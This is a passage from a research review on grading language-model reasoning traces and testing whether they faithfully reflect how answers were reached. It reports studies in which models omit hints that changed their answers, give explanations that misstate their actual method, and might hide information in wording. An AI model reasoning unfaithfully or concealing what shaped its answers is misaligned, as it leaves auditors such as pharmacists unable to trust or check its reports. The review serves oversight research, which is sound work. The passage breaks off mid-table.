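Reasoning models often try an approach and then drop it, so graders need a rule for errors that the model later corrects. The grading instructions in *OPV* (2025) count a wrong step as correct if the model later fixes it properly. Suppose a model writes a patient's weight as 66 kg, notices that the notes are in pounds and starts again from 30 kg. The trace passes under the *OPV* rule, but a strict search for the first false step would flag it. The *OPV* rule makes sense for judging whether the argument supports the answer, though the strict search may suit a ward where someone could skim the trace and copy down the wrong weight.

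### Judging each step

Guo and colleagues built a checker that sends each step to a language model along with the question and the rest of the solution. The later steps are included as context for where the argument is heading, but the model is instructed to judge only whether the step follows from what came before. It is also instructed to ignore calculation errors, because other software can often handle them. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, the checker had an F1 score of 83.4% for finding faulty solutions, compared with 75.9% when the same model was used as an ordinary judge. F1 is the harmonic mean of sensitivity and precision, which is the share of flagged solutions that are faulty.

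*GPRM* (2026) makes more use of the later steps. It checks whether each step is valid in itself, whether it still serves the question and whether later steps use it reasonably. It also carries earlier verdicts forward as it moves through the trace. Checking how later steps use a step requires a finished trace, which an auditor normally has. To score a step while the model is still writing, a system would first have to generate the rest of the trace.

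*The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness* (2026) calls a judge's mistake under-critical when the judge accepts every step of a faulty solution, and over-critical when it rejects a step in a sound one. Over-critical mistakes become more likely as traces get longer. If a judge wrongly rejects 1% of sound steps, independently of one another, it will find fault with about 26% of sound 30-step traces and 63% of sound 100-step traces. A judge that is accurate on single steps can therefore be useless for deciding whether a whole trace is sound.

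### Combining the judgments

Suppose a judge scores nine steps at 0.95 and one at 0.2. The table shows the overall score under four common rules, and how deleting a step affects it if the other scores stay the same. The geometric mean of ten scores is the tenth root of their product.

| Rule | All ten steps | Without the 0.2 step | Without one 0.95 step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.875 | 0.950 | 0.867 |
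| Geometric mean | 0.813 | 0.950 | 0.799 |
| Minimum | 0.200 | 0.950 | 0.200 |
| Product | 0.126 | 0.630 | 0.133 |

Averaging step scores can mask a serious error in a long trace. Advani scored each step 1, 0.5 or 0 and called a trace flawed if its mean fell below 0.8. An otherwise correct trace with one completely wrong step therefore counts as flawed if it has four steps (mean 0.75) but not if it has ten (0.90), even if the answer depends on the wrong step. Advani acknowledges that averaging can miss failures of the argument as a whole.

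The minimum fits the idea that an argument is only as good as its weakest step, but one mistaken low score from the judge gives the whole trace a low score. The product would be the probability that the whole trace is right if each score were an independent probability that its step is right. In practice, it penalizes long traces. Forty steps scored 0.95 each have a product of 0.129, almost the same as the ten-step trace with an obvious error.

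Process reward models, which are trained to score each step, have different conventions for combining those scores. In its tests, *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) multiplied the scores from models that classify steps as right or wrong, such as Math-Shepherd, and took the minimum for models that give each step a numerical score, such as OmegaPRM. Both choices followed earlier papers.

Deleting the faulty step raises the score under all four rules, although it leaves a gap in the argument. Under the product rule, deleting a good step raises the score too. *StrictPRMBench* (Zheng, 2026) tested how much this matters when a model rescores the shortened trace. Zheng deleted a step from one of the 32 traces for each problem, returned the shortened trace to the pool and checked whether the top-scoring trace changed. Across seven scoring models and two sets of mathematics problems, it changed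 9.6 percentage points more often under the product rule than under the geometric mean, 10.1 points more often than under the minimum, and 12.7 points more often than under the score of the last step alone. For a recent scoring model from Qwen, the difference was only one to two points and could have been due to chance.

The combining rule can change the reasoning a user sees with little or no change in accuracy. Using the Qwen scorer on unedited traces, Zheng found that the product and the geometric mean picked different traces on 121 of 500 school problems and 216 of 500 harder ones. Both rules gave 447 right answers on the school problems, and they gave 372 and 369 on the harder ones. Most of these switches may be harmless. When people compared traces chosen by different rules from unedited pools, the majority had no preference in 374 of 420 cases.

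### What each kind of checker needs and misses

| Checker | What it needs | What it tends to miss or get wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison with expert reasoning | A worked solution to each question, and usually an expert | May reject a valid route that differs from the worked solution |
| Process reward model | Many training examples with a label on each step | Missing steps, which receive no score, and errors the labels reward |
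| General text measures | The question and the trace | False steps in ordinary wording |
| Model grader with a rubric | A capable model and clear instructions | Missing steps and claims with too little support |
| Consistency scan | The trace and the answer | False claims that lead to the stated answer |
| Formal proof checker | The question and argument in a formal language | Mistakes in the translation, and false facts entered as assumptions |

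Researchers usually measure the other methods against expert comparison, but it is slow. Guo and colleagues had mathematics graduate students judge solutions with the official ones in hand, and had a different expert review each judgment in each of three rounds. That is feasible for a few hundred solutions, but not for every answer a hospital system produces.

Once trained, a process reward model takes little compute to run. *ScalePRM* (2025) contrasts it with an outcome reward model, which reads a solution and gives a single verdict on the final answer. A process reward model also gives a verdict on every step, and some write a reason before each verdict. These verdicts depend heavily on where the training labels come from. To avoid paying people to label steps, *Math-Shepherd* labelled each step by whether continuations from it tended to reach the right answer. In the dosing case, a continuation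 from "66 kg" still reaches 400 mg because of the maximum dose, so this method would label the misreading a good step.

ROSCOE (2023) is a collection of automatic measures that score reasoning steps without needing labels for them. It rates properties such as grammar, how informative the steps are and how closely they match the source text, which it calls faithfulness. *Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?* (Ling, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applied it to four recent models. On school mathematics, all four scored between 0.81 and 0.83 for faithfulness and between 0.94 and 0.96 for grammar. Their traces may have been that similar, but measures of this kind are also insensitive to small changes that matter, such as replacing "pounds" with "kilograms", which alters one word but ruins the calculation.

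Model graders have largely replaced such measures because they can be given a rubric that lists what to look for. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) gives two example prompts. One has the model read from the start and stop at the first error. The other has it act as a competition official who awards full marks only to a complete argument with no gaps. Even with such instructions, graders can accept poorly supported arguments. In an example from *Hard2Verify* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro made a general claim in a competition proof but showed it for only one input. Human graders caught this, but Seed-OSS-36B, a fairly strong open-weight checker, accepted the step without mentioning the problem.

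Consistency scans are the least demanding check. Santano used Claude Opus 4.6 to check, in a fixed order, whether the reasoning failed to engage with the question, contradicted itself, was incoherent, reached a different conclusion from the answer (a reversal), raised points that the answer ignored, or was too thin to have produced the answer. The first match decided the label, which made the model less likely to label everything a reversal. On 60 labelled transcripts, the scanner had a precision of 0.96 and a sensitivity of 0.71, but it did not correctly label any of the five with self-contradictory reasoning. This kind of scan would also pass the dosing trace with the misread weight.

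A formal proof checker such as Lean accepts an argument only if every inference follows by fixed rules. If a step is missing, the check fails unless the software can fill the gap itself. Abandoned attempts don't matter because only the finished proof is checked. The weak point is translation, because a person or another model has to restate the question formally, and the checker will accept a valid proof of the wrong statement. In the dosing case, the checker could confirm the multiplication and the maximum, but if the translation listed "weight = 66 kg" as a given, it would accept that weight whether or not it was correct.

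### Missing steps and abandoned explorations

Ling and colleagues distinguish flaws inside a step from flaws in how the steps fit together, such as a missing or redundant step. Checkers that judge one step at a time are poorly suited to finding missing steps, because a missing step gives them nothing to judge. Ling and colleagues also had the four models look for errors in PRMBench, a set of solutions with known faults. Without the correct answer, the models found the first error in 71–77% of solutions with logically invalid steps, but in only 48–59% of solutions in a category that includes missing conditions, although that category also contains other subtle faults.

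People also have difficulty noticing missing steps. In *Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025), 800 participants each saw one explanation of a model's moral judgment about an image and a short text. They reported an error in 39% of explanations with a missing step, 69% of those with a contradiction and 66% of those with an invented detail, compared with 16% of clean explanations. A missing step therefore raised the rate by only about 24 points, less than half the effect of either other fault. Vision-language models given the same task also struggled most with omissions. Omissions were also the most common flaw in the explanations that six such models wrote naturally. Which steps are necessary is more debatable in a moral argument than in a calculation, so these rates may not apply to drug-dose calculations.

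The effect is larger in mathematics. Madiraju (2026), in *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity*, deleted a required step from worked solutions and asked four models of up to 26 billion parameters whether the answer followed. The models passed 78–99% of the shortened solutions. The largest model flagged 29% of solutions with an invented fact but only 5% of those with a deleted step. Passing a shortened solution is defensible, since the question was whether the answer followed and a reader can often supply a missing line of arithmetic. The results show that the models were insensitive to gaps, not that they accepted bad arguments.

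An auditor may still care about gaps that a reader could fill. If a trace contains only "the calculated dose exceeds the maximum, so give 400 mg", the conclusion is reasonable, but nobody can tell whether the model converted the weight. The rubric would have to require the weight, the unit and the calculated dose.

Abandoned explorations create the opposite problem, because they leave errors in the text that no longer matter. If step scores are combined by taking their mean, minimum or product, a false step in a dropped branch lowers the overall score just as much as a false step that supports the answer. Santano avoided this by treating it as normal to explore several directions before settling on one. *GPRM* checks how later steps use each step, which could also help, because the answer cannot depend on a step that nothing later relies on.

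### Grading the most confident traces

An auditor who can't grade every trace has to choose which ones to grade. Pathak and colleagues' Filtered Reasoning Score focuses on a model's most confident traces because deployed systems often use confidence to choose an output. To measure confidence in a trace, they averaged the model's probabilities for the least likely 10% of its tokens, since most other tokens are predictable whether or not the argument is good. They ranked all of a model's traces on a benchmark by this average and kept the top 10%.

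GPT-4o-mini then graded a random sample of 50 of these traces. It gave each trace a mark s from 1 to 5 for internal consistency, the flow between steps, the usefulness of each step and grounding in the question. The score for one trace is

score = ¼ Σ (s − 1) / 4

where the sum runs over the four marks. Marks of 5, 4, 4 and 3 give 0.75. The Filtered Reasoning Score is the average over the sampled traces, and the table multiplies it by 100.

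| Model | Accuracy | Filtered Reasoning Score |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 73.5% | 68.1 |
| Phi-4-Reasoning | 68.9% | 69.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 68.2% | 88.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 42.9% | 79.9 |

These are four of the nine open-weight models in the study, with results averaged over six benchmarks. Qwen2.5-7B was the most accurate of the nine but came seventh on the new score. The smallest DeepSeek model was eighth in accuracy and second on the new score.

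The score shows whether a model's more confident traces are also better reasoned. When Pathak and colleagues narrowed the sample from the most confident half of the traces to the top tenth, the larger DeepSeek model's average score rose from 85.7 to 88.5, but Phi-4-Reasoning's fell from 81.5 to 69.7. Accuracy would not have revealed this problem, since Phi-4-Reasoning was slightly more accurate on the confident traces (79.3% against 77.1%). Its confident traces often contained a short solution followed by repetitive text. Repetition is easy to predict, so it raised the confidence measure while making the trace worse.

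That example also shows why the score does not measure soundness. A correct derivation followed by pages of repetition can get a low mark, and the four marks do not record whether the answer depends on a particular error. Easy questions do not seem to explain the results, because 22% of the selected traces came from problems the model solved in at most four of 16 attempts, and only 16% came from problems it solved every time.

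The score has some practical value. Across 54 combinations of model and benchmark, it predicted how much better the reasoning was in a model's most confident trace than in a random one, with a correlation of 0.49. The correlation fell to 0.37 when a different model, Claude Haiku 4.5, graded the outcome. Plain accuracy did not significantly predict this improvement. Pathak and colleagues also compared their rubric with a process reward model. The two sets of scores were nearly unrelated across all traces (a correlation of 0.15) but agreed well on the confident ones (0.78). They take this as evidence that the filter matters more than the choice of grader. The low correlation across all traces also shows that two reasonable ways of scoring the same unfiltered traces can give very different results.

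### How often right answers rest on faulty reasoning

Guo and colleagues studied competition mathematics, and Advani studied small models on general benchmarks. Ovalle, Ross and colleagues (2025), in *Beg to Differ*, compared traces in six languages. Their results range from under 1% to nearly 70%.

| Study | Models | Questions | What counts as faulty | Graders | Share of right answers with faulty reasoning |
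|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues | QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1 | 146 competition problems | Any step that doesn't follow | Mathematics graduate students | 50% |
| Advani | Three models with 7–8 billion parameters | School mathematics, science and questions that combine several facts | Mean step score below 0.8 | Three language models | 50–69%, depending on the model |
| Ovalle and colleagues | Six open-weight models | Multiple-choice questions, mainly factual | The trace doesn't support the model's answer | One language model | 0.6–2.0% in English, 6.3–8.9% in Korean |

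In the olympiad study, the models answered 117 of the 146 problems correctly (80.1%), and graders accepted the reasoning behind 58 of those answers (49.6%). The faults included circular arguments, calculation errors and guesses, such as assuming that a pattern seen in a few cases always holds. A claim guessed this way is unproven but may well be true. The graders saw the official solutions and the results of an automatic answer check, which may have affected how they read the arguments.

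Advani's study covers 10,734 traces, including some that the models wrote with extra help, such as reference text or an instruction to check their work. GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash graded the steps, and their agreement on a sample of 500 had a kappa of 0.657. Advani gives the example of a model that finds 15% of 80 by multiplying by 0.2 but writes the result as 12, which is right only because the second error cancels the first. Such cases were most common on questions that combine several facts, where the rate for Qwen-2.5-7B reached 84%. The agreement among the graders is encouraging, but it doesn't show that expert readers would have flagged the same traces.

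Ovalle and colleagues ran a narrower test on about 65,000 traces. They translated the non-English traces into English, removed the final answer and asked Llama 4 Scout which option the remaining text supported. They counted a trace as inconsistent with its answer if Llama 4 Scout picked a different option or could not identify one. Inconsistency was much more common when the original answer was wrong (3–13% in English and 18–28% in Korean). In the other four languages, the rates for right answers were 0.7–2.7%, so the high Korean figures could partly reflect poor translation. The researchers checked translation quality on only 30 traces, all in Spanish.

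The judge is a weakness here as well. It agreed with human readers about which answer the trace supported in only 15 of 24 test cases. Those cases were probably harder than most, because a judge that made errors this often on all traces would have flagged far more than 2% of the English ones. In one published example, the trace rules out option A and supports option D, but the judge labelled it as supporting A. When only 1% or 2% of traces are flagged, mistakes like this could account for a fair share of them.

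### Graded proofs by frontier models

None of the models in the table is at the 2026 frontier. The best recent evidence on stronger models comes from proofs, which are graded on the argument itself and usually have no final number to guess. *AutoFyn Technical Report* (2026) describes tests of five models on the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad, which appeared after their training data ended. A complete proof received seven points, and a proof with a gap at any essential step received none. A different frontier model from the proof's author audited every run, and three past olympiad medallists reviewed the audits.

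Claude Fable 5 completed the whole contest in its developer's own coding agent and in the AutoFyn agent system. Weaker models left gaps, and their scores depended heavily on the agent software. GLM 5.2 averaged 20.7 points out of 42 in its developer's agent and 32.0 in AutoFyn. None of the 18 runs by models below the frontier solved the third problem.

Models perform unevenly on other proof tests. In *QEDBENCH* (2026), experts graded university-level proofs by five models, including GPT-5 Pro, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The models were nearly perfect on proofs with a standard procedure but struggled when they had to search for and construct an object. Their proofs often read like graduate-level work but got a precise implication wrong. All five models are older than Claude Fable 5, so the current best models may not share these weaknesses.

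### Why the rates differ so much

The same trace can pass or fail depending on the criterion. Guo and colleagues' graders would fail the dosing trace that misreads the weight but still reaches 400 mg, because its first step is false. Advani's rule would fail a three-step version of that trace, which scores 0.67, but pass a ten-step version with no other errors, which scores 0.90. Ovalle and colleagues' judge should pass both versions, because the text supports the stated answer. Ovalle and colleagues' low rates therefore don't contradict the high ones.

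It matters just as much whether harmless errors are counted. In the physics study by Yeadon and colleagues, the rate is 16% when counting every error and 1% when counting only errors in steps that the answer depends on. Neither Guo and colleagues nor Advani made this distinction, so their figures of 50% and above are not estimates of how often an answer was right by luck.

Right answers to harder problems are also less likely to rest on sound reasoning. Guo and colleagues used the same models and criterion for all their problems, and the graders accepted the reasoning behind 54% of right answers from a Chinese preliminary contest but none of the 13 right answers to International Mathematical Olympiad problems. With only 13 answers, the true rate for Olympiad problems could be as high as about 20%, but that would still be far below 54%.

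Stronger models should reason better, and Claude Fable 5 did produce complete olympiad proofs, in contrast to those 13 failures. But the comparison isn't clean, because the newer model ran inside agent software and its task was to write proofs. In Advani's study, Qwen-2.5-7B had the highest rate of flawed reasoning despite its relative strength. Advani suggests that its longer traces gave it more chances to make mistakes. Length alone is not a convincing explanation, though, because under an averaging rule extra steps lower the score only if they are worse than the others. Ovalle and colleagues made a cleaner comparison by running Qwen3-32B with and without its thinking mode. With thinking on, the inconsistency rate for right answers in English fell from 1.2% to 0.6%.

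Question format also affects how often a model can be right by luck. Song, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Is Large Language Model Performance on Reasoning Tasks Impacted by Different Ways*, gave five older models the same problems as short-answer, multiple-choice and true-or-false questions. Human graders accepted the reasoning only if every step was correct. On logic problems where the right response was "false", GPT-4o chose correctly 97% of the time but reasoned correctly only 68% of the time, so at least 29% of its responses paired a correct choice with flawed reasoning. A model that miscalculates can still see that a proposed answer is wrong, or guess. On multiple-choice mathematics, GPT-4o reasoned correctly on 94% of questions and chose correctly on 89%. A dosing model would therefore be more likely to be right for the wrong reason if an auditor asked "Is 400 mg correct?" than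 if the auditor asked for the dose.

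## Testing whether the written reasoning produced the answer

Checking the steps of a reasoning trace can't show whether they produced the answer. A model could copy a dose from a colleague's note and still write a correct calculation for it. Researchers therefore use perturbation tests, which edit the question or the trace and record what happens to the answer.

Asking the model how it got the answer isn't a reliable test, because it can describe a method it didn't use. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of how Claude 3.5 Haiku internally computed 36 + 59. The model partly relied on a kind of lookup table for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60. When asked for its method, it described ordinary digit-by-digit addition with carrying. Both methods give 95, so a reader checking the explanation would find no error.

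### Six ways to intervene

The easiest test to run is to give the model the same question twice, once with reasoning and once with an instruction to give only the final answer. If the model gives a dose of 400 mg both times, it did not need the written calculation to reach that dose, but it may still have used the calculation when it wrote one. The answers may also match simply because the question is easy. *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) reports that answers with and without reasoning matched mostly on questions where the model already had a strong belief, whereas unfaithful reasoning was more common where its belief was weak. Matching answers are therefore a poor indicator of unfaithful reasoning. If the answers differ, writing something before answering made a difference, but the content of the reasoning may not have mattered. Barez and colleagues cite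 experiments in which models solved problems they had previously failed when they were allowed to write meaningless filler, such as rows of dots, before answering.

Cutting the trace short shows when the answer is settled. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) cut traces after each sentence and looked at what the model answered from what remained. If the model already answers 400 mg after "the child weighs 66 pounds", the later steps did not decide the dose. Reasoning that a model writes after its conclusion is fixed is called post-hoc. But a model may also reach its result halfway through the trace and use the rest to check it. Lanham and colleagues warn that reasoning can be unfaithful without being post-hoc, and that post-hoc reasoning can still be faithful. For instance, a model could do the calculation internally and then write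 it out accurately.

Inserting a mistake into a written step tests whether the model uses that step. Suppose a researcher changes "66 pounds is 30 kg" to "66 pounds is 20 kg" and lets the model continue. A model that relies on this line should now answer 300 mg. If it still answers 400 mg, it may not have used the written steps, or it may have gone back to the question and corrected the weight without writing the correction down. The correction would be welcome on a ward, but the trace would no longer match the answer. Some mistakes are unsuitable for this test because they don't change the final answer. Changing 30 kg to 40 kg raises the calculated dose to 600 mg, but the maximum limits it to 400 mg, so even a model that followed every step would appear not to have used the altered one.

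In a paraphrasing test, someone rewrites the trace in different words with the same meaning, and the model answers from the new version. The answer should stay the same. If it changes, the original wording could have carried information hidden from readers (steganography), or the paraphrase could have dropped a unit or a "not". An unchanged answer is only weak evidence that the trace produced the answer, because a model that ignores its trace would also pass.

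Removing one step at a time can show which steps affect the answer. If the model still answers 400 mg without the line that converts pounds to kilograms, that line had little effect by itself. But the next line, "30 × 15 = 450", contains the same weight, so the model can still read it there. Models can also reach one result by several internal routes. Barez and colleagues give the example of √144, which a model might recall, calculate and match to similar problems all at once, so deleting a line of the working may change nothing. Removing several lines together addresses the repeated text but not the internal routes. A changed answer is also ambiguous, because a trace with a missing step may be unlike anything the model would write, and the model's behaviour on such text is hard to predict.

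In a hint test, a researcher adds a line such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B", where B is wrong, and keeps only the cases in which the model switches to B. If the trace never mentions the professor, it omits something that apparently changed the answer. But some switches happen by chance. If any added sentence would make the model switch at random on a four-option question, it will pick the hinted option a third of the time. Mentioning the professor doesn't prove that the hint changed the answer either, because the model can name the professor and still rely on its own analysis. If a model ignores hints, the test has no switched answers to examine.

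### From biased prompts to hint studies

Two papers from 2023 established most of these methods. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin and colleagues reordered the multiple-choice options in the prompt so that the correct one was always in the same position, such as B. Barez and colleagues recount that GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often followed this pattern to a wrong answer, and that accuracy fell by as much as 36%. In their explanations, the models justified whichever option they had picked and never mentioned the ordering. Lanham and colleagues altered the reasoning trace itself by cutting, corrupting or paraphrasing it, or by replacing it with filler.

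In 2025, Anthropic, which develops Claude, applied the hint test to two reasoning models, giving them both right and wrong hints about the answers. *Reasoning models don't always say what they think*, by Chen, Benton and colleagues, reports that when the models used a hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's traces mentioned it 25% of the time on average and DeepSeek-R1's 39%. The Decoder's *Anthropic study finds language models often hide their reasoning process* gives lower rates for potentially harmful prompts, 20% for Claude and 29% for R1, and reports that the rates also fell on harder questions. Chen and colleagues cautioned that their tasks did not require reasoning, so the results might not carry over to tasks that do.

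Tests from early 2026 compared models' reasoning traces with their answer text. In *Lie to Me* (2026), GPT-OSS-120B acknowledged hints in 93.0% of its traces and none of its answers, while Step-3.5-Flash did so in 97.8% and 3.0%. A companion study, *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), found that the rate of such gaps depended on the type of hint. It was 72.2% for hints about the model's own supposed earlier answer and 38.7% for hints giving someone's opinion. Some of the longest traces hit an output limit, but this could have changed the overall rates by at most about three percentage points. An auditor who can read only the final explanation could therefore miss an influence that the model openly acknowledges in its full trace.

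### Contradictory answers to ordinary questions

In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) looked for unfaithful reasoning traces without planting cues in the prompts. They asked models pairs of questions that must have opposite answers, such as whether X is south of Y and whether Y is south of X.

In one pair of questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash was asked whether the Ajay River in India is south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. It compared their hemispheres and correctly answered no. When the places were swapped, it argued that "south of" means little for places on different continents, and incorrectly answered no. It answered no in 198 of 200 samples for the first question and 126 of 200 for the second. The pair suggests that something other than the stated argument favoured "no", although either trace could seem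 sensible on its own.

The main test used 4,834 pairs, with ten responses to each question. A pair counted as unfaithful only if three conditions held:

- The model's accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points.
- Across similar questions, the model leaned towards yes or no by at least five points.
- The question it did worse on had the answer it leaned away from.

Suppose a model answers yes to 60% of questions about whether one film came out later than another, when the correct answer is yes for only half of them. A pair of questions, one with the answer yes and one with the answer no, counts if the model gets nine of ten responses right on the first and three of ten on the second.

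GPT-4o-mini had the highest rate of unfaithful pairs, at 13.49%, followed by Claude 3.5 Haiku at 7.42%. Reasoning models had much lower rates, with 0.37% for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.14% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a small reasoning budget had two unfaithful pairs (0.04%), but it declined to give a clear answer at least once on 27.1% of the questions. With the largest budget it did so on 6.5%, and it sometimes invented reasons for a yes or a no. Arcuschin and colleagues estimate that about 2% of the pairs are still ambiguous, so rates far below that could come from badly posed questions.

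The order of the words might also change which facts a model recalls. If a model recalls one release date for a film in the first question and another in the second, it could follow its reasoning faithfully both times and still contradict itself. Among the eight models with at least 30 unfaithful pairs, only the facts changed in a median of 52% of those pairs. Only the argument changed in a median of 18%, which differences in recall can't explain. Arcuschin and colleagues also found signs of the yes-or-no bias in the models' internal activations before any reasoning began. They consider the direction of causation unproven, which seems right for the pairs with changed facts.

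The researchers also searched for illogical shortcuts in correct answers to problems from the Putnam, a difficult university mathematics competition. One problem is to find every n for which some positive integers a, b and c satisfy 2aⁿ + 3bⁿ = 4cⁿ. Claude 3.7 Sonnet tried a single set of values for n = 2, wrote that it had examined the constraints carefully, and concluded correctly that only n = 1 works. In a separate chat, the same model judged that step invalid. Reasoning models took fewer such shortcuts than ordinary models from the same three developers. The example is clear evidence of unsound reasoning but weaker evidence of unfaithfulness, because a model may rely on a bad step while writing and recognise the fault only when asked to check.

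### Mehta's study of voting and faithfulness

Majority voting doesn't change the reasoning traces, so it shouldn't make them more faithful. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (Mehta, 2026) nevertheless reports a very large effect for one model. The study gave four models 100 school word problems from the GSM8K test set. Each model answered with 1, 5 and 20 samples at temperature 0.7, and a majority vote decided the final answer. Each model also gave a direct answer at temperature 0, which was just a number, without reasoning. A trace scored 1 (faithful) if its answer differed from the direct answer and 0 if the two matched.

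| Model | Accuracy with 1, 5 and 20 samples | Faithfulness score with 1, 5 and 20 samples |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 78%, 90%, 86% | 0.54, 0.51, 0.50 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78%, 74.3%, 74.3% | 0.27, 0.89, 0.66 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 81%, 86%, 83% | 0.26, 0.21, 0.22 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 98%, 99%, 98% | 0.44, 0.48, 0.54 |

The only statistically significant change in accuracy was GPT-5.2's gain at five samples (p = 0.031). Mehta suggests that Claude "overthinks" by second-guessing correct first impressions when it has to produce several traces. But each sample is a separate run, and its input doesn't indicate how many others there will be.

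The way the score works also rules out a real effect of this kind. If a₀ is the direct answer and Aᵢ is the answer from trace i, the score for one problem is

S = (1/N) Σᵢ 1[Aᵢ ≠ a₀]

Every trace comes from the same distribution, so the expected value of S is the probability that any one trace disagrees with a₀. More samples reduce the estimate's variance but don't change its expected value, and the vote has no effect because it isn't in the formula. With 100 problems, a one-sample score of 0.27 has a standard error of about 0.04, so chance can't explain a rise to 0.89. The other three models' scores stayed much closer to constant, as expected.

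Truncated traces and misread answers may have inflated the faithfulness scores. Each trace was limited to 1,024 tokens, and if the software found no clearly marked answer, it took the last number in the text. A trace that stopped in the middle of a calculation would probably give a number that didn't match the direct answer, so it would score as faithful. Such errors may also have lowered accuracy. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 got only 78% on problems where DeepSeek-V3.2 got 98%, and the far older PaLM-540B had come close to 78% on the same test set with voting.

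But the same token limit and answer-reading rules applied at every sample size, so by themselves they should have raised all three of Claude's scores equally. Enough truncation to explain the scores would also have made the five-sample vote much less accurate, and it was still right 74.3% of the time. A fault in the direct answers would explain the scores better. If a direct answer was missing or unreadable, it would differ from every trace's answer, and all the traces for that problem would score as faithful with no effect on accuracy. The software sent 100 requests at a time and had to handle rate-limit errors, which could have lost more answers in one condition than in another.

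The published figures lead to the same conclusion. With one sample, Claude was right on 78 of 100 problems and matched its direct answer on 73, so the direct answer was right on at least 51. With five samples, the vote was right on about 74 problems, so both the vote and the direct answer were right on at least 25. If at least three of the five traces had agreed with the vote on each of those 25, at least 15% of all traces would have matched the direct answer, but only 10.9% did. Either the right answer won many votes with just two samples, or the recorded direct answers changed between conditions. Mehta gives no counts of truncated traces, failed requests or unreadable answers, so the cause is unsettled. A count of missing direct answers in each condition might settle it.

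Other numbers in the study are inconsistent or impossible. Accuracy on 100 problems must be a whole percentage, but the paper reports 74.3%. The margin of error around Claude's one-sample score should be about ±0.09, not the reported ±0.04. All eight effect sizes for faithfulness are larger than yes-or-no baseline scores allow. For Claude at five samples, the paper reports 2.73, but the maximum is about 1.97 even if the five-sample scores had no spread. The reported total of 10,400 requests is exactly enough to generate the traces, leaving none for the direct answers.

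Even without these problems, the score would largely measure how well a model can do arithmetic without writing it down. A model that can do this gets a low score, even if it then writes out the steps accurately. A trace also counts as faithful if it changes a correct direct answer to a wrong one. The study therefore gives no good reason to think that voting makes traces more or less faithful.

### Whether leaving out a hint makes a trace unfaithful

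Barez and colleagues argue that a reasoning trace isn't an adequate explanation of a model's answer until someone has tested it. In their view, the steps in a faithful trace affect the answer, and the trace includes every critical cause of that answer. They add that the reasoning should be sound, but relax this requirement because a model can reason badly and report that reasoning accurately.

They also worry about how researchers use traces. They had GPT-4o classify 1,000 recent papers on chain-of-thought reasoning and found that 21.7% depended on the trace being a true account of the model's computation, including 14 of the 35 medical papers. They still consider traces useful for communication and monitoring.

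*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) replies to an earlier version of that paper. Both sides agree that models leave out hints. In Zaman and Srivastava's tests of three small models, at least 80% of the switched answers came with a trace that didn't mention the hint. But they argue that a trace has to omit things because it compresses a computation spread across a whole network, and that an incomplete trace isn't necessarily false.

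To test whether the written reasoning affected the answer, researchers took the traces that didn't mention the hint and replaced each one with three dots. More than 20% of the answers changed in many settings, and 60% changed in one, which shows that the traces had affected those answers. They also trained models to forget single reasoning steps. For at least half of the traces they could test with Llama-3.2-3B, making the model forget one of the steps changed its answer.

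Their next measure is the chance that at least one of k traces mentions the hint. If c of n switched samples mention it, the chance for that question is

faithful@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k samples from n. For a hint from a professor, Gemma-3-4B reached about 90% with 16 samples, while the other two models stayed below 50%. Hints hidden in metadata or visual marks barely improved. Zaman and Srivastava take the rise as a sign that many traces are merely incomplete. It is weak evidence, because a model that mentioned the hint at random in 13% of its traces would also reach 89% with 16 samples. In any case, a pharmacist reads the trace that comes with the answer and doesn't get to pick the most candid of 16.

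Swapping traces between prompts was more informative. Let p(x, c) be the probability of the hinted answer when the model sees question x and trace c, and let xₕ and cₕ be the question with the hint and the trace written in response to it. Then

direct effect = p(xₕ, c) − p(x, c)

indirect effect = p(x, cₕ) − p(x, c)

Suppose the hinted answer starts with a probability of 10%. If adding the hint to the old trace raises it to 25%, the direct effect is 15 points. If using the new trace without the hint raises it to 30%, the indirect effect is 20 points. With the professor's hint, the indirect effect was above zero for all three small models on all three sets of questions, even though none of the traces mentioned the hint. The traces contained arguments for the hinted answer, and those arguments made the models more likely to choose it.

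Some of these results depend on a poor detector. The model that classified whether traces mentioned the hint agreed with manual labels 80% of the time, but only 36% of the traces it flagged actually mentioned the hint, and it flagged only 31% of the traces that mentioned it. Zaman and Srivastava repeated the dots and forgetting tests on traces that contained no words from the hint, and their conclusions held.

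Their evidence shows that a trace can help cause an answer without revealing what prompted it. For example, a colleague's note may lead a model to write a calculation that fits the note, and that calculation may then determine the dose. A pharmacist reading the trace couldn't tell that the note had influenced the calculation. That omission is the problem for a safety audit, whether or not it counts as unfaithfulness.

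### How the classifier changes the rate

Measuring how often traces mention a hint also requires a rule for what counts as a mention. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) applied three classifiers to the same 10,276 traces, in which 12 open-weight models had switched to a hinted answer. The first searched for 38 word patterns, such as "the professor suggested". The second added a panel of three language models to judge traces that matched no pattern. The third, Claude Sonnet 4, judged whether the trace presented the hint as a reason for the answer.

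| Classifier | All traces | DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen3.5-27B | OLMo-3.1-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
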